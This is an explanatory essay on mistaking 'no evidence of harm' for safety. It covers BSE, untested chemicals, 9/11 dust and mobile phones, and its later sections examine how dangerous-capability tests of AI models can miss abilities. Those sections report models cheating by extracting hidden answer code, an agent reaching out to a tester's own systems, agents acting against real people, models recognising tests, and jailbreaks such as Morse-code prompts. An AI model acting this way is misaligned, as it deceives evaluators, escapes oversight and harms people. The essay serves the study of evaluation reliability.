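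His defence is weakest for the end of 1995. Calman endorsed newspaper advertisements by the Meat and Livestock Commission that appeared as late as that December. He told the Inquiry that by then he had serious doubts about how well MAFF's controls were working, which the public knew nothing about. He had tried to get a franker statement about the breaches, but MAFF officials overruled him on the wording.

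Van Zwanenberg and Millstone are harsher than the Inquiry. They argue that policy makers kept claiming certainty in public when they knew that nobody could be certain. Their main evidence is that SEAC warned in May 1990 against ruling out any risk, a few weeks before Gummer told MPs that there was "clear scientific evidence" that beef was safe. Government scientists had also made sure that senior policy makers knew the controls would only reduce people's exposure to BSE, but policy makers told the public that the controls kept all potentially contaminated material out of food.

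This charge is compatible with much of the Inquiry's verdict. A minister can sincerely believe that a risk is remote while knowing that no scientist is certain of it. The Inquiry's finding that the government did not lie rests on ministers' belief that the risk was remote. It does not settle whether a minister who claimed "clear scientific evidence" believed that evidence existed. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone have the better case on that question, because SEAC had just told the government how little anyone knew.

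They also think that MAFF put the meat trade first, but the BSE Inquiry found that it was not MAFF's policy to favour farmers at the expense of consumers. Letters about protecting exports fit either account, since officials who thought the risk to people was remote would have seen no conflict between protecting exports and protecting consumers. In February 1988, John MacGregor, the Agriculture Minister, refused to pay for the destruction of sick cattle, even though his officials had argued privately that the government would otherwise be blamed if BSE turned out to infect people. This is more telling evidence, because he put money ahead of a danger his officials had raised, although Southwood's committee got the decision reversed within months.

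Some MPs and bereaved families thought the Inquiry had been too lenient. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard, Paul Tyler, a Liberal Democrat, said the report showed that ministers had given Parliament misleading answers but did not address whether they had done so deliberately. The parents of Victoria Lowther, one of the first victims, asked through their MP why nobody was standing trial. Brown replied that Phillips had listed individuals' failings but did not blame any one person for the tragedy.

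Of the mistakes that the Inquiry attributed to named people, Pennington counted 18 by doctors, 15 by vets, 5 by scientists, 17 by other civil servants and only 4 by ministers. Doctors, vets and scientists therefore made nearly two thirds of the mistakes, and their professional training made them better placed than the ministers to judge what the search for human cases could have found.

Cummings thinks that arguing from a lack of evidence helped the early research, for instance when scientists had to choose which species to test for BSE. She therefore disagrees that officials and scientists should never have argued this way. Scientists who rely on a guess about scrapie can go on to test it and may find that it was wrong, but ministers and officials treated the Southwood committee's guess as settled. Phillips made a related criticism, that the government gave too much weight to views that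 were "necessarily provisional for lack of data".

The Inquiry also admitted that its lessons rest on hindsight, and some of them do. In the early 1990s Richard Lacey and Stephen Dealler, microbiologists in Leeds, argued in the media that BSE might infect people, and a committee of MPs attacked Lacey for it. The Inquiry found that some of the microbiologists' conclusions were speculative, extreme or wrong, but that many had since proved right. It also found that "with hindsight" the public concern they caused had been beneficial. If BSE had turned out to be harmless to people, the same campaign would probably look like a needless scare.

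The criticism of the categorical statements depends less on hindsight, because doctors inside government made it at the time. Deirdre Hine, who became Chief Medical Officer for Wales in 1990, and her colleagues Stephen Palmer and Roland Salmon told the Department of Health that they were unhappy with its flat assertions that beef was safe. They could see that the department was claiming more than anyone knew, even though they did not yet know that BSE would infect people. A medical officer at the department replied that he was surprised they put "so much effort into challenging the views of colleagues" who were more senior and had "frequent access to the real experts in the field".

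## Industrial chemicals, World Trade Center dust and mobile phones: three searches compared

BSE is one of the cases in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a two-volume report by the European Environment Agency (EEA). According to *Early Warning*, a summary by the United Nations disaster programme UN-SPIDER, the second volume (2013) concludes that people have often misread "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm" when the relevant research was not available.

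The EEA's cases cannot show how often this happens, because most concern things that turned out to be harmful. People may have made the same mistake about many harmless products, but few researchers write case studies of mistakes that hurt nobody. Industrial chemicals, the dust from the World Trade Center and mobile phones are a better test, because people had looked for harm to very different extents.

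### Chemicals without test results

In 1984 the US National Research Council reported that 78% of high-volume chemicals lacked even minimal toxicity information. High-volume chemicals are those that companies make in or import into the United States in amounts above a million pounds a year. *Toxic Ignorance* (Roe, Pease and colleagues, 1997), a similar survey for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 100 of these chemicals. It searched public sources for a basic set of health tests that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had agreed on in 1990, and could not find the full set for 71 of the chemicals. The sample included only chemicals that regulators were already paying attention to, so the share among all high-volume chemicals was probably higher.

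The gaps in testing varied by type of harm. More than 90% of the chemicals had a test for acute toxicity, which usually means checking whether a short exposure kills an animal. But 53% had no test for effects on reproduction, 63% had none for cancer, and 86% had none for damage to the immune system. For most of these chemicals, a manufacturer could truthfully have said there was no public evidence of harm to the immune system, because there was no public test. Roe and colleagues added that a lack of assurance is not proof of harm.

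In its own 1998 count, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that 43% of high-volume chemicals had no public data on basic toxicity and that only 7% had data on all six properties it checked, which included effects on wildlife. EPA then asked companies to volunteer the missing information on about 2,800 chemicals. EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* reports that by July 2004 companies had agreed to sponsor 2,222 chemicals, while 330 eligible ones still had no sponsor.

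Companies had already done much of the testing. Of the roughly 11,600 existing studies they reported, 59% had never been public. Before companies reported them, an outsider who found no evidence about a chemical could not tell whether nobody had tested it or a company had kept the results to itself.

Companies proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the properties in question. They filled many of the other gaps by estimating a chemical's effects from those of similar chemicals. British officials had similarly used scrapie to judge the risk from BSE. But a company can check its estimates against measurements of other chemicals in the group.

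The programme was still unfinished more than 18 months after the 2005 deadline for publishing all the data, when Environmental Defense Fund's final assessment, *High Hopes Low Marks*, described it as "limping toward the finish line". Companies had volunteered partly because the law made it hard to compel them. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported in 2005 that the law generally left EPA with the costly job of obtaining data on existing chemicals. In Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*, the group's lawyer Karen Florini complained that the legal system did not distinguish chemicals known to be safe from those that nobody had tested. Companies could sell either kind equally freely, so the mistake the EEA described was built into the law and did not depend on anyone misunderstanding an official statement.

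In 2016, Congress amended the law to make it easier for EPA to order tests and to require the agency to have at least 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation at a time. Each evaluation can take three years or more. At that minimum pace, EPA would need about four centuries to evaluate 2,800 chemicals, though it can set some aside as low priority.

### Undone science

In 2010 the sociologist Scott Frickel and colleagues described "undone science" as research that is unfunded, unfinished or generally ignored by scientists, but that campaigners or community groups think is worth doing. The people who decide what to study also decide which harms scientists can find.

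*Science for precautionary decision‑making*, a chapter of the EEA report, shows how unevenly researchers spread their attention across chemicals. Grandjean counted how often chemicals appeared in nearly 120,000 articles that 78 environmental and toxicology journals published between 2000 and 2009. Lead appeared about 8,900 times and mercury about 4,400 times. Thirteen high-volume chemicals that EPA had listed as priorities for research appeared 352 times in total, and five of them never appeared. EPA first published its list in 2006, but coverage was no better in 2010 and 2011.

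Grandjean partly blames the scientific tradition of repeating studies until a conclusion is secure. Repetition makes findings more reliable, but it also leads researchers to keep studying hazards they already know about. His count covers only journals, so it would miss company tests like the thousands that came out through EPA's programme.

Funding also affects what researchers study. According to *More or less precaution?*, another chapter of the European Environment Agency's report, the European Union spent €28.5 billion over two decades on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and only about 3% of it went to studying possible hazards. That share might be enough if testing a product costs much less than inventing it. A company can also control who can study its products. In 2009, twenty-six American academics complained that they could not study genetically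 modified seeds properly because the companies that owned the seeds restricted access.

### The air in Lower Manhattan

When the World Trade Center collapsed on 11 September 2001, it covered Lower Manhattan in dust containing asbestos, lead, glass fibres and concrete. Fires at the site burned until December. On 18 September Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the EPA, said she was glad to reassure New Yorkers that "their air is safe to breathe". *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded that the EPA did not have enough data or analysis to say so. The report lists when EPA managers first had results for each pollutant in outdoor air.

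| Pollutant | First air results |
|---|---|
| Asbestos | 13 September |
| Benzene | 17 September |
| Mercury | 18 September |
| Lead, cadmium, chromium, manganese and PAHs (tar-like chemicals from fires) | 20 September |
| Dioxin and PCBs (toxic, long-lasting compounds) | 28 September |
| Fine and coarse particles | 4 October |
| Total suspended particles | Never measured |

Another EPA document dates the lead results to 18 September. Even so, the city was covered in dust, and Whitman spoke more than two weeks before EPA had its first measurements of fine particles. The agency had good reasons for being slow, since its New York office had been evacuated, much of the area had no power, and the police were treating the site as a crime scene.

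EPA had searched hardest for asbestos, and it had found some. More than a quarter of the dust samples it had analysed by 18 September contained more than 1% asbestos, the level it was using as a sign of significant risk. EPA had originally chosen that level because it was the smallest amount one kind of microscope could measure, not because lower amounts were safe. Dust had clogged the filters in 24 of the first 69 air samples, so nobody could analyse them. From 18 September EPA also tested the air with a method that counts only fibres longer than 5 micrometres, but most of the asbestos fibres at the site were shorter.

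EPA's regional officials later told the Inspector General that "safe" had referred only to the long-term effects of asbestos in outdoor air on healthy adults in the general public. The press releases generally made clear that workers at the site needed protection, but left out the other limits. A parent reading them could not have known that "safe" did not apply to children or to the dust in the family's flat.

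The White House also made the press releases more reassuring. Its Council on Environmental Quality had EPA delete a sentence from the 16 September release that described asbestos samples as a concern for cleanup workers and for people returning to offices near Water Street. EPA replied to the Inspector General that such coordination was normal in a disaster and that it had never withheld its data. The Inspector General found no sign that EPA had tried to conceal the data.

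In this case EPA itself, rather than the public, went from a limited search to a claim of safety. But the Inspector General cites a telephone poll indicating that the public did not believe the air was safe.

On 30 October EPA said that it had not found levels of contaminants that posed a significant health risk to the general public. By then it had results for every pollutant in the table except total suspended particles. Whitman had made the agency's strongest claim earlier, when it had the fewest results.

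Whitman may still have been largely right about outdoor air and the general public. More than a year later, a draft EPA evaluation concluded that the outdoor air was unlikely to have harmed people away from the site, with the caveat that their exposure in the first few days was unknown. This conclusion did not cover rescue and cleanup workers without respirators. In early results from a Mount Sinai School of Medicine study, 78% of the rescue and recovery workers sampled had suffered lung ailments in the months after the attack. Physics Today's *EPA’s scientific independence questioned once again over 9/11 air quality* later reported that 16% of all site workers had respiratory problems and that they were twice as likely as the general population to develop serious ones. By September 2023, according to the New York City Fire Department, illnesses linked to the site had killed 343 of its members,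 as many as died on the day of the attack.

### Mobile phones and brain tumours

Researchers have studied mobile phones for much longer. In May 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified the radio waves that phones emit as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". IARC (2018) explains that the evidence from people was "limited". Some studies, though not all, had found more cases of glioma (a brain tumour) or acoustic neuroma (a tumour on the nerve from the ear) among phone users, and the experts could not rule out bias.

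Most of the worrying results came from case-control studies, in which researchers ask people with and without a tumour how much they used a phone in the past. The Interphone study compared 5,190 patients with 7,658 other people in 13 countries. It found essentially no increase in risk overall, but a small one among those who reported the most hours of calls. Patients looking for an explanation of their illness may overestimate their past calls. Some studies that found no overall increase show signs of such errors. Their patients had more tumours than expected on the side of the head where they said they held the phone, but fewer than expected on the other side. A phone is unlikely to protect the far side of the head, so some patients had probably misremembered which side they used.

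WHO later commissioned a review of the human evidence, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024). It included 63 articles from 1994 to 2022, with participants from 22 countries. The table gives the combined results for people who used mobile phones, compared with those who did not or did so only occasionally. A relative risk of 1 means that both groups had the same risk.

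| Tumour | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 1.01 | 0.89 to 1.13 |
| Meningioma (tumour of the brain's lining) | 0.92 | 0.82 to 1.02 |
| Acoustic neuroma | 1.03 | 0.85 to 1.24 |
| Pituitary tumours | 0.81 | 0.61 to 1.06 |
| Salivary gland tumours | 0.91 | 0.78 to 1.06 |
| Brain tumours in children and young adults | 1.06 | 0.74 to 1.51 |

For glioma, the data are compatible with an increase of up to 13%. About 6 people in 100,000 develop a glioma each year, so a 13% increase would mean less than one extra case per 100,000. The result for children and young adults is less reassuring, because an increase of 51% would still fit the data. The risk of the three most studied tumours did not rise with years of use or hours of calls. Karipidis and colleagues concluded, with "moderate certainty", that mobile phones do not increase the risk of any of these tumours.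 Moderate is the highest rating a study of this kind can get under their system, because researchers cannot decide who uses a phone.

Other studies avoid the problem of faulty memory. A 2024 study asked more than 250,000 people about their phone use and then followed them. It found no increase in brain cancer, Pappas reports in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*. Researchers in New Zealand used cancer records instead, and found that glioma became slightly less common between 1995 and 2020, while phone use became almost universal. Elwood and Karipidis (2026) say in *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization’s programme* that these records can reasonably exclude a 15% increase in risk for all users, even if tumours take 20 years to appear.

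The records would also show a large increase among the heaviest users, but only if there were enough of them. If phones multiplied the risk by 2.5 for a tenth of the population, the national rate would rise by 15%, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.15. If they doubled it for only 1% of people, the national rate would rise by 1%, which would be too small to notice.

In 2013 the EEA listed phone radiation among the emerging technologies that called for prudence. Since then, the absence of evidence that phones cause brain tumours in adults has become good evidence that there is no large risk, because researchers studied the question in several ways, each with different weaknesses, and for long enough for slow-growing tumours to appear.

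### Harms the phone studies cover less well

The evidence is much thinner on other questions. Karipidis and colleagues found no eligible studies of brain tumours or leukaemia in adults living near phone masts or broadcasting antennas. WHO commissioned 13 reviews of radio waves and health, and Elwood and Karipidis report that confidence in the evidence was low or very low for many topics, including fertility and pregnancy. Environmental Health News' *Scientific review links cell phone radiation to negative pregnancy outcomes* (2026) describes a newer review that found evidence suggesting possible risks such as premature birth, which studies of brain tumours cannot confirm or rule out.

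Animal experiments also disagree with the human evidence. The WHO-commissioned review of animal studies reported, with high certainty, that male rats exposed to radio waves developed more gliomas and more tumours of the heart's nerves. It relied heavily on a study by the US National Toxicology Program in which exposed male rats lived longer than unexposed ones, and so had more time to develop tumours. Teams in Japan and Korea later repeated part of that study and found no significant increase in tumours, according to *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026), a commentary by Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA.

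But each team had only 70 rats in a group, and gliomas are rare in rats. If exposure doubled their frequency from 2% to 4%, a team could expect about three cases in the exposed group and one or two in the unexposed group. It could not tell that difference from chance. ARPANSA acknowledges that the studies may have had little power to detect small increases. Three critics quoted in Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project* argue that the design biased the studies towards finding nothing. The new results make the American findings less convincing, but they cannot rule out a modest effect.

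There is undone science here too. The National Toxicology Program's *Cell Phone Radio Frequency Radiation* explains that the American equipment reproduced 2G and 3G phone signals, not 4G or 5G, and that the institute behind the research plans no further exposure studies.

An ARPANSA spokesperson told Pappas that the evidence as a whole provides reassurance that wireless technologies within the exposure limits "do not pose a risk to human health". Karipidis, who works for ARPANSA, is more cautious in his overview with Elwood, where they write that the information on many topics was too limited, poor or inconsistent for firm conclusions. The spokesperson's reassurance is well supported for brain tumours in adults, but it covers every kind of harm, including those researchers have barely studied.

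## Why a test can miss what an AI model can do

Epidemiologists looking for brain tumours among phone users had decades of cancer records. People who test an AI model before its release may have only weeks or days to work, and they are often looking for a kind of harm that nobody has caused yet. How well the model performs also depends partly on the instructions and tools they give it.

In April 2024 researchers at Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests for AI models. Some of the tests involve a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker disrupt or take over a program by putting more data into part of a computer's memory than it can hold. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of these flaws. About two months later, Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better tools, and the model exploited 71% of the flaws at its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times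 (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*). Paying customers had been using GPT-4 Turbo since November 2023.

A test like this has six steps, and testers can miss a capability at any of them:

1. Threat: the testers decide what harm worries them, such as an unskilled criminal using the model to break into a hospital's computers.
2. Tasks: they choose exercises to stand in for that harm.
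3. Set-up: they choose a version of the model and give it prompts and tools.
4. Attempts: they decide how many times the model can try each task.
5. Score: they decide what counts as a success.
6. Conclusion: they infer from the score whether the model could help the criminal.

### Tasks that stand in for the threat

Testers cannot let a model attack a real hospital, so they use substitutes. The buffer overflow tasks involve short programs with one kind of flaw. A real intruder would have to find out what software the hospital runs, find a flaw in a much larger program, and move between machines without anyone noticing. A model could do badly on the buffer overflow tasks but be very good at a part of the attack they don't measure, such as writing emails that trick staff into giving away their passwords.

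Barnett and Thiergart warn that criminals may use a model in ways the testers never thought to try. Testing the skills needed for an attack one at a time can also mislead. A model that narrowly fails each test may look safe, but it could learn what it lacks from examples or documents that someone gives it during the task.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when people asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. A tester who asked in ordinary English could have seen only refusals.

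More realistic tasks can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a testing company, EquiStamp, whose clients wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which the model would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that buying information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

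### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

Project Naptime gave GPT-4 Turbo the kind of tools a human security researcher would use, including a way to browse a program's code, a debugger for watching it run, and a way to run short programs the model wrote itself. The "elicitation gap" is the difference between what a model does in a particular test and the most that anyone could get it to do. Researchers don't know the most a model could do, so they can only compare one set-up with a better one, and the gap they measure is a minimum.

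The twentyfold gain, from 5% to 100%, includes the benefit of extra attempts. The gain is about fourteenfold if we count only first attempts with the new tools.

A 2024 study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that on some tasks the choice of elicitation method made much more difference than the choice of model version, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). *Frontier Lag* also cites a 2025 study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, in which the ranking of models on mathematical problems could change with the prompt format, the random numbers used to generate answers, and even the hardware.

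Small losses can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if testers make nine choices and each preserves 95% of a model's ability, 63% is left. If each preserves 90%, only 39% is left. The calculation treats the losses as independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A model that can write its own tools, for example, may lose little when testers forget to supply one.

The number of attempts matters most when a model succeeds only occasionally. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, a tester who lets it try 10 times has an 82% chance of seeing only failures. An attacker who can run it a thousand times will almost certainly get a success, but still has to recognise it. Recognising a success is easy in hacking, where a program crashes or reveals a password. In biology, checking a single suggestion could take weeks of laboratory work, so extra attempts help the attacker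 less.

Testers sometimes have good reasons to withhold tools from an AI model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave AI agents internet access in its hacking tests because real attackers have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access, and resumed most of its testing at the start of October. The controls were clearly necessary, but if they remove something an attacker would have, a low score is less reassuring.

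### Refusals, cheating and broken tasks

A model may refuse to answer a question that it could answer correctly. Testers who count the refusal as a wrong answer confuse what the model can do with how its developer trained it to respond.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured these separately for 12 commercial models. They tested each model's knowledge of chemical and biological hazards with multiple-choice questions. Then they had an automated agent try, over several messages, to talk the model into giving dangerous help, and rated how usable any help was. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted, and those that resisted well did not give less usable help when they did comply. For some models, the companies' own filters silently blocked a large share of exchanges, up to 78.6%, so the testers could not see what the model itself would have answered.

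Refusals protect the public while they work, but users may find a wording that gets round them, and anyone who steals a model can retrain it to stop refusing. To find out what a model can do, testers need a version that doesn't refuse. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version as well as the final one.

That evaluation ran into a different scoring problem. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs:

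| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Working 11,400 hours would take a full-time employee more than five years. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI progress.

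Counting cheating as failure makes sense in a test of honest programming. But in a search for dangerous abilities, it can hide an important one, because a model that can extract hidden files would be useful to an attacker.

A model can also fail because the task is impossible. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that no model could have solved it. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. A less persistent model would probably have scored zero, which would have looked like inability.

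### What outside testers can see

Outside testers can check a developer's work only as far as the developer lets them. Some told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Testers often have to share a single connection with a usage limit, which they reach before they can finish a thorough evaluation. This leaves them with fewer attempts and less time to improve their prompts and tools.

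Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed these problems on companies giving access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and free use of models from companies. It lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, of which 12 involved a partnership with a developer. The other three were on Chinese models that anyone can download, made by DeepSeek and Alibaba.

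Developers can also restrict what testers publish. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, came with heavier restrictions. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's concern, which is reasonable, was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is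 missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Apollo Research (2026), another testing organisation, argues that this is a reason to give outside testers deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internal workings. Developers worry that such access could expose their secrets. Song and colleagues suggest building secure systems in which testers cannot directly see a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and developers cannot see exactly which tests are run.

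### Models that pass nearly everything

A test becomes less informative when a model passes almost all of it. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long these would take a person instead of timing someone. The model also failed too few tasks to show where its limit lay.

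In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks, including much longer ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that public models were improving rapidly in abilities relevant to AI research, but that these abilities were "getting harder to measure".

METR had also added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to train models for work like this, where a computer cannot check the answer, so the weakness in judgement is probably real. But the models might have done better with other prompts, and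 finding out is slow because a person has to assess each answer.

### From a score to a conclusion

A model that passes a test can do at least what the test required, but if it fails, the testers know only that it failed with the prompts and tools they used. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests therefore cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

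Song and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that current tests were "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". More than 100 people from 11 countries had discussed their draft at a conference in Singapore. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who took part as individuals.

A test cannot show with certainty that an AI model lacks a capability, because nobody can show that no better prompt exists. Barnett and Thiergart go further and write that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. But the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test is to detect the capability if the model has it, which testers can estimate by going through the test's steps.

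Suppose testers judge that, if a model has a dangerous capability, there is an 80% chance that their tasks call for it (the numbers here are invented). If the tasks do, there is a 70% chance that the prompts and tools are good enough to bring it out. If each earlier step succeeds, there is a 90% chance that the testers allow enough attempts and a 95% chance that they score the result correctly. Multiplying these gives the test's sensitivity, a 48% chance of detecting the capability if it exists. A null result would then lower a 20% prior probability of danger to about 12%. If better prompts and tools raised the 70% to 95%, a null result would lower it to about 8%. Even if everything except the choice of tasks were perfect, the sensitivity would be 80%, and a null result would still leave a probability of about 5%.

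How well testers must draw out a model's abilities depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could, in principle, show that a model does not help people do harm. Testers would only need to be better than the likely attackers at getting dangerous help from it. They could probably outdo amateurs, especially if they had a version of the model without safeguards, but perhaps not a government with large resources and its own specialists. A model that caused harm by acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out.

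A null result can also go out of date. Within about two months, CyberSecEval 2's score for GPT-4 Turbo had become a poor guide to what the model could do, because other people had built better tools for it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can test it again when new tools appear, and can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded a model, they can keep adding tools and training to it, and nobody can recall the copies.

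Developers have also used tests to decide whether it is safe to train a more powerful model. They look for warning signs, meaning weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If they find none, they assume they can safely continue training for a while. Barnett and Thiergart object that the warning signs might appear at the same time as the dangerous ability, or so soon before it that the next test comes too late.

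Academic papers can also give a misleading picture of AI by testing models that are already out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They compared the models in each paper with the best one available to the public at the time of testing, using an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, a gap about a third larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

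Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the testing dates, because only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave one. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model scored on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The larger figure may therefore be too high, although researchers who report their dates may also choose models more carefully.

The wording of the papers makes the problem worse. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models in the study. Some newer models can work through a problem at length before answering, and users can often turn this "reasoning" on or off. Only 21.2% of the full papers on such models stated which setting was used. A reader who learns that "AI cannot diagnose" a disease may not realise that the researchers tested a cheap, two-year-old model with its reasoning turned off.

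These papers were not evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of them with better models, so they cannot say how many of the conclusions would change. But a policymaker who relied on such papers could easily underestimate what current models can do.

### Tests that overstate the danger

Tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is if the tasks are easier than causing real harm. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. A two-hour task is one a skilled newcomer could finish in two hours. An employee who knows the project might be much quicker, so a model with a two-hour time horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in two hours.

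Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared models' time horizons, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time, on METR's tests and on research work at OpenAI and Google. The horizons based on METR's tests were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. Naam estimated some of the horizons from models' scores on a general index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but they are large enough to suggest that tests using tidy tasks overstate models' abilities.

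The comparison is less reassuring about hacking. A researcher needs a model to complete a particular task, usually on the first few tries, but a criminal can attack hundreds of organisations and needs to get into only one. A model that fails 80% of the time could still be very useful to the criminal.

Scores can also be too high because of how people train and grade models. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a test, the companies may be training on it. In their study of chemical and biological hazards, Jin and colleagues used another AI model to grade the answers and asked three human experts to check a sample. The AI grader ranked the models roughly as the experts did, but on a 100-point scale it rated the harmful answers 18.4 points more usable than the experts did. It also rated the models' resistance 23.8 points higher, which made them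 look safer. Jin and colleagues therefore used the grades only to compare models, not to measure how dangerous any of them was.

Knowledge tests also leave out the physical work. A model that does well on a multiple-choice exam about dangerous viruses cannot grow one, and someone following its advice would still need equipment, materials and practical skill.

An easy test can still help rule out danger. If a real attack requires everything in the test and more, and a model fails the test even after skilled people have done their best to get it to pass, the model is unlikely to manage the attack. But many models now score highly on routine hacking tests, and passing an easy test doesn't show whether a model could carry out a real attack. To find out, testers need harder and more realistic tasks, which are expensive to build and, as AISI found, can be dangerous to run.

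## AI developers' reports of finding no dangerous capability, checked against their tests

In January 2024 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 gave people "at most a mild uplift" in how accurately they could describe the steps of making a biological weapon. "Uplift" means how much better people do with an AI model than without it. Bloomberg then reported this finding about test scores as a finding that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats.

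OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the experiment. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks covering the stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release. Specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

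The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and the students scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for the biologists and 0.41 points higher for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The biologists had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools, and nobody had more than five hours.

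### Gary Marcus's objection

Researchers who make many comparisons will find some that look significant by chance, so they often set a stricter standard for each one. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons. Comparing accuracy on five tasks in each of two groups gave ten comparisons, which alone would lower the cut-off to 0.5%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and so made no correction.

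Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have used this test. The correction guards against searching through many possible effects until one looks real, but OpenAI's obvious question from the start was whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. Marcus guessed that the mistake was unintentional. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the correction as the core of the criticism of the study.

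Marcus was right about the main question, and such a correction makes a small study much less sensitive. Suppose GPT-4 improves biologists' scores on a task by half a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a medium effect. With 25 people in each group, an ordinary one-sided test would detect the improvement about 54% of the time. Lowering the significance cut-off to 0.5% would reduce that to about 19%.

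OpenAI wrote that the study could detect only very large effects. It also pointed out that when testing for danger, missing a real one may be much worse than raising a false alarm, which is a good argument against the correction it had used.

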